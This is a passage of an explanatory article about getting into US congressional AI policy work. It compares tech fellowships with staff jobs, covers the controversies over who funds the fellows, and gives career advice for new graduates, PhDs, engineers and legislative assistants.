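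Moore told Bordelon that TechCongress refuses corporate money. Its first backer was Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, but by 2023 it relied on foundations such as Knight and Ford. Moore also said TechCongress avoided fellowships on a single technology, and called it "a red flag" when an applicant wanted to work only on AI. TechCongress has nonetheless run a one-off AI Safety Fellowship.

Newer criticism concerns controls on chip exports to China. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* pointed to Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. (Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement, many of whose members worry about catastrophic risks from AI.) Banks's office did not respond when the newspaper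 asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill. The timing is weak evidence that the fellow influenced it, because many national security hawks support export controls for their own reasons. Horizon said that host offices decide what fellows do. The newspaper counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

Donors also want different things. Nvidia, which helped fund the AAAS cohort, makes the chips whose sale abroad the GAIN AI Act would restrict. Heinrich and Rounds each had a Horizon fellow and an AAAS AI fellow in 2023, so neither senator depended on a single group of donors for advice on AI.

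The financial argument against Horizon has since weakened. In 2025 Moskovitz moved an Anthropic stake worth about $500 million to charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The transfer makes it harder to argue that Moskovitz would profit personally from AI rules, but it does not address Raji's objection to Open Philanthropy's (now Coefficient Giving's) view of AI.

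Some sponsors and critics support disclosure. David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that the public should know exactly where fellows come from. The register Moore had proposed two years earlier would list the original source of a fellow's funding, any organisation that passed the money on, the amount and the host office. It would have revealed, for instance, that Horizon gave AAAS $150,000 towards its AI cohort. Moore's proposed lobbying ban is narrower and would apply only to a former fellow's own host office. Neither measure would satisfy Stretton, whose rule would stop a fellow with AI-company funding from working on AI at all.

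### Do offices trust fellows less because of who pays?

There is little sign that they do. Heinrich and Rounds took AAAS fellows less than a year after AI fellowships began to spread through the Senate, and the Commerce Committee gave its Horizon fellow a permanent job. Heinrich's spokesperson told Politico that the senator's Horizon fellow always worked under senior aides. Offices have good reason to tell a reporter that, but the claim also fits what Shorr heard about how fellows normally work.

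In Shorr's interviews, fellows earned trust by being useful. One fellow admitted probably creating extra work at first, because colleagues had to fix mistakes, but became someone they could rely on by taking over some of their tasks. However, Shorr conducted the interviews five years before the Politico articles and did not ask about funding.

Funding may matter more outside the office. If opponents of a bill can point to a fellow's sponsor, as the Washington Examiner did with Banks, a cautious chief of staff might keep the fellow off the bill where technical knowledge would help most. No host office has said it does this. An aide to Wyden told Bordelon that more money for permanent experts would reduce the need for fellowships, but called fellowships an "essential pathway" for recruiting specialists in the meantime.

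Hiring permanent staff would not keep industry money out of Congress. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported in June 2026 that a technology industry nonprofit had flown a dozen congressional aides to Austin, where they met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws. A trip is worth far less than a year's salary, but some of these aides were helping to draft the federal AI bill.

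## Which route do career advisers recommend, and for whom?

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that grew out of effective altruism and advises people who want to do good with their careers, recommends both routes. Broadly, it suggests that people with science doctorates try for a fellowship before seeking a staff job, and that new graduates can start in Congress. Its reasons are spread over several pages written at different times, and some no longer hold.

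The main page on staff jobs, 80,000 Hours' *Congressional staffing*, gives pay figures from 2013, though at least part of the page dates from 2023 or later. For its research, 80,000 Hours interviewed a current staffer, a former intern and two senior federal employees. It rates legislative jobs with committees and party leaders highest. Its contacts said that individual staffers on appropriations committees, which set agencies' budgets, had raised or cut an agency's budget by about $100 million. The case for leadership jobs is much weaker, because 80,000 Hours says it doesn't know much about what leadership staff do.

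On the same page, 80,000 Hours says that people with science or technology doctorates should consider the AAAS fellowship over becoming a staffer directly. It explains why in an older article, which must date from between 2013 and 2023 because it describes the fellowship as "over 40 years" old. Fellows can usually serve in more senior roles than they would otherwise be offered, and they join a network of 3,000 alumni. The drawbacks are that they have no job by default when the year ends and may find it hard to return to academia.

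This advice compares federal agencies with Congress more than fellowships with staff jobs. Almost all AAAS fellows went to agencies. 80,000 Hours ranked the now-closed Presidential Management Fellows Program above most congressional staff jobs, and thought people should aim for the executive branch in the long run because it has more high-impact senior positions. Much of that argument doesn't apply to someone who wants to work in Congress, and the cuts since 2025 have weakened it for everyone else.

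A newer guide, 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, came out before the November 2026 elections but still mentions the closed programme. It calls fellowships "among the best entryways into policy work" because they combine experience, funding, training and contacts. It also describes a common route through staff jobs, which is to work for a member who is active on AI and later move to a committee. It doesn't say how to choose between offers from a fellowship sponsor and a congressional office.

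80,000 Hours is less sure about the value of technical training. Its *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (February 2026) says technical expertise counts for more in think tanks and agencies than in most congressional roles. It also warns against spending years on a doctorate if the key decisions on AI may come soon. The staffing page is more positive about doctorates, but lists their value for getting science and technology committee jobs as an open question. Someone who already has a doctorate should use it, but starting one in order to work in Congress looks like a mistake.

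### Which advisers have a stake?

Some advisers run the fellowships they recommend. TechCongress publishes advice for engineers who want to enter policy. Ly (2025), who was its communications intern, ends an advice article in *#AskTechCongress* by praising TechCongress. Horizon runs Emerging Tech Policy Careers, a free website that 80,000 Hours repeatedly refers its readers to. Open Philanthropy, which paid for Horizon's first fellows, has also been 80,000 Hours' largest donor.

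The Horizon Institute for Public Service has a long guide to the competing AAAS fellowship, with separate sections on placement in agencies and in Congress, but the narrated version dates from July 2024, before the cuts to federal agencies.

Advice from outside effective altruism is not always independent of it. On its *science technology policy* page, the careers office at Washington University in St. Louis sends students to Horizon's fellowship database and 80,000 Hours' job board. A student who hears about the same fellowships from a university, a careers charity and a sponsor may therefore be hearing a single opinion. Fellowship sponsors advertise for applicants every year, but staff jobs have no comparable promoter, and many congressional offices fill vacancies through people they already know.

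### Are there staff jobs to get?

Congress has few jobs for AI specialists. Moore's 2021 estimate implies that fewer than 0.6 per cent of legislative staff had a technical background. Since 2022, another 15 to 20 TechCongress fellows have taken staff jobs, or roughly five a year. That is a useful gain on such a small base, though some of the fellows have probably left.

Applicants cannot tell from the title "fellow" alone who would employ them or whether the job has an end date, so they should ask. Representative Nathaniel Moran, for example, is hiring an AI fellow to work alongside the aide who already covers the subject, according to Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*. Moran does not sit on the committees that handle most major AI bills, so he cannot call on their experts. The announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes a "paid position"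 in Moran's Washington office, and Irwin describes the fellow as personal staff. This suggests that the office will pay the fellow, who would then be a congressional employee, but Irwin does not name the source of the money.

Irwin expects other members to follow Moran. Committees would have to hire on a larger scale to make up for the staff they have lost. Lenhart (2026), in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*, blames the losses on cuts that Speaker Newt Gingrich made when Republicans took the House in the 1990s. House committees had 1,947 staff in 1994, 1,258 in 1995 and 1,170 in 2023.

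Lenhart joined the House antitrust subcommittee as a TechCongress fellow in 2020 and worked in Congress until 2023. The subcommittee spent 16 months investigating Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook, collecting nearly 1.3 million documents and interviewing more than 240 people. A fellow who serves from January to October could contribute to only part of an investigation that long.

The change of House majority in January 2027 will move committee jobs from Republicans to Democrats. Committees customarily give the majority about two-thirds of their staff budget, so if they divided 1,170 jobs in that proportion, about 390 would move. This rough figure includes clerical staff, and only a handful of the jobs will involve AI. Still, Democrats with relevant experience have an unusually good chance of a committee job this winter, while Republicans will be competing with experienced colleagues who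 have just lost theirs. The total number of jobs may not grow. Lenhart points out that Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, did not include rebuilding the staff in his published list of priorities.

Julie Chon got in this way. She spent six years in finance, volunteered on John Kerry's 2004 presidential campaign and found work with Senate Democrats through people she met there. The Banking Committee hired her when Democrats won the Senate in 2006, and she later helped shape the derivatives rules in the Dodd-Frank Act, according to 80,000 Hours. She didn't need a fellowship, but it took her more than two years to reach the committee.

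Timing also favours staff jobs for anyone deciding now. Horizon's deadline for 2027 passed in August, and AAAS's usual deadline passed in November. TechCongress will open its next round in summer 2027 for fellows who start in January 2028. Scientists may still be able to apply through AAAS partner societies, whose deadlines may differ.

Congress could also create technical jobs that don't depend on a member or a majority. From 1974 to 1995, its Office of Technology Assessment gave lawmakers independent analysis of new technologies. Max Moran (2026) of the Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinises the executive branch, wants to revive the office. He argues in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that lawmakers now have few trustworthy sources of information besides industry. Members of both parties have introduced another bill to bring the office back, Will (2026) reported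 in November in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a similar body with about 100 employees in *Creating a Science and Technology Hub in Congress*. Such an office might suit an engineer who dislikes party politics, but nobody can apply to it yet.

### Do free fellows create jobs or replace them?

An office that likes having a technologist could take a new fellow every year and never pay for one, or a good fellow could persuade it that the work deserves a salary.

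Some offices hire their fellows as permanent staff, as Ron Wyden's did with Soghoian. But many of these hires probably fill jobs that would have existed anyway. Kathuria's broad portfolio, for example, looks like an ordinary legislative assistant's.

The evidence that fellows replace staff is also weak. The number of House committee staff fell from 1,320 in 2021 to 1,170 in 2023, while TechCongress was growing and Horizon was starting up. But that total covers staff working on every subject, so we can infer almost nothing about technologists from it. The best evidence would be the records of individual offices, since an office that has hosted five fellows and hired none is probably using them as free labour.

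### Four people choosing a route

**A new graduate** with a computer science degree should usually look for a staff job. Most new graduates don't qualify for TechCongress or AAAS. Rutgers University tells its students that Horizon accepts people who graduate by summer 2027, but Horizon would not place them in Congress. 80,000 Hours thinks Congress is a good place to start straight after a first degree, though it warns that the first year or so may consist of office work and letters. The job doesn't have to involve AI, because staff leave often and an aide already in the office is well placed to take over the subject when a colleague goes.

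A congressional office may run its own fellowship. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF NEWS* reports that Matthew Margo, a 2026 finance graduate, became a technology policy fellow for Representative John Moolenaar after an internship at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Horizon's think tank track may suit someone who would rather do research than answer phones.

**A person with a doctorate in machine learning** should usually choose a fellowship. It lets them skip the junior jobs, and a year is long enough to find out whether the work suits someone used to research. All three programmes are options. TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship* describes an early-career track that is open even to people who have finished their PhD coursework but not their dissertation. TechCongress is the simplest choice for someone set on Congress, though Horizon pays more and may offer a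 second year.

The advice is reversed for someone offered a committee job that covers AI, because such jobs are scarce and their holders tend to stay longer, while fellowships will open again next year. A researcher who wants to use technical knowledge every day should look at think tanks and agencies before either route into Congress.

**An engineer with ten years in industry** should also prefer a fellowship in most cases, because congressional offices usually want legislative experience for jobs at a suitable level. The main risk is that an engineer who could not live on a legislative assistant's salary may end up leaving Congress after a year. The fellowship could still be useful preparation for a policy job elsewhere, but such an engineer should plan on that from the start.

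Some engineers already know people in Congress, perhaps because they have advised a regulator or testified at a hearing. A Democrat with these contacts should apply for committee jobs this winter and try for a fellowship in 2028 if that fails. A Republican with the same contacts has less reason to hurry.

**A legislative assistant who is offered a fellowship** should usually keep their current job. The main benefit of a fellowship is getting into Congress, and the assistant already works there. Leaving would also mean trading a permanent job for one that lasts about a year. It makes sense for the assistant to ask to add AI to their portfolio before considering a move.

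The assistant may still have good reasons to accept. If the member is retiring, as Schakowsky and Lummis are, the job will end anyway. A committee fellowship could also provide a specialism that the assistant's own office can't. Money may matter too, since Horizon pays far more than most legislative assistants earn. The assistant should ask the current employer about coming back and not rely on a vague promise.

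### How to turn a fellowship into a job

No sponsor has published figures on which fellows get hired, so this advice rests on how offices work and on a few individual careers. The choice of host office probably matters most. Binghamton University reports that most Horizon fellows receive several offers, so they can risk asking awkward questions. Before accepting, a fellow should ask how many previous fellows the office has hosted, how many of them it hired, and whether it expects to have money for another salary.

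The member's prospects matter too. A fellow has less to gain in the long term from a member who is retiring or likely to lose than from one who may soon chair a committee. According to 80,000 Hours, a committee chair's personal staff are more likely to get onto the committee's staff. A well-connected member can help someone's career even after losing, though few fellows will be as lucky as Jessica Tuchman Mathews, one of the first AAAS fellows in 1973. She worked for Representative Mo Udall and then played a key policy role in his presidential campaign. Udall lost the nomination but recommended her to Jimmy Carter, and she joined Carter's National Security Council.

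A fellow also has to choose between a narrow portfolio and a broad one. Yalini Prabhakaran, a 2026 TechCongress fellow, works on AI, intellectual property, antitrust and surveillance for the Democratic staff of the House Judiciary Committee, according to TechCongress. Stephen Duraiswamy, in the same class, covers subjects from space to education for Representative Matt Van Epps, a Republican. Prabhakaran's work is better preparation for a specialist job, and the Judiciary Democrats will probably have more of those to fill in January. Duraiswamy's is closer to what most legislative assistants do, and there are far more of those jobs. A fellow who wants to be hired by a personal office should volunteer for some of its routine work outside technology.

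80,000 Hours also warns that past work or even donations can tie a person to one party for many government jobs. An engineer with no political history should therefore choose a host whose party they would be happy to work for over several years.

Fellows have good reason to look for jobs in other offices rather than wait for an offer from their own. Moore told Congress in 2021 that some offices advertised jobs without naming the member, which made it almost impossible for outsiders to spot a good match. Moore asked for a single job board covering every office. Fellows already work in the building, so they can find out about vacancies by asking. According to 80,000 Hours, people trying to enter a new part of Washington normally have 20 or 30 informal conversations.

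Fellows who want to stay do best to raise the subject of a job by early summer. House offices get their budgets a year at a time, and a chief of staff who hears in June has time to set money aside or plan around a colleague's departure. Asking early is especially important for early-career TechCongress fellows because the 2028 class, if it keeps the current calendar, will finish in October, just before the elections and about two months before a new Congress starts hiring.
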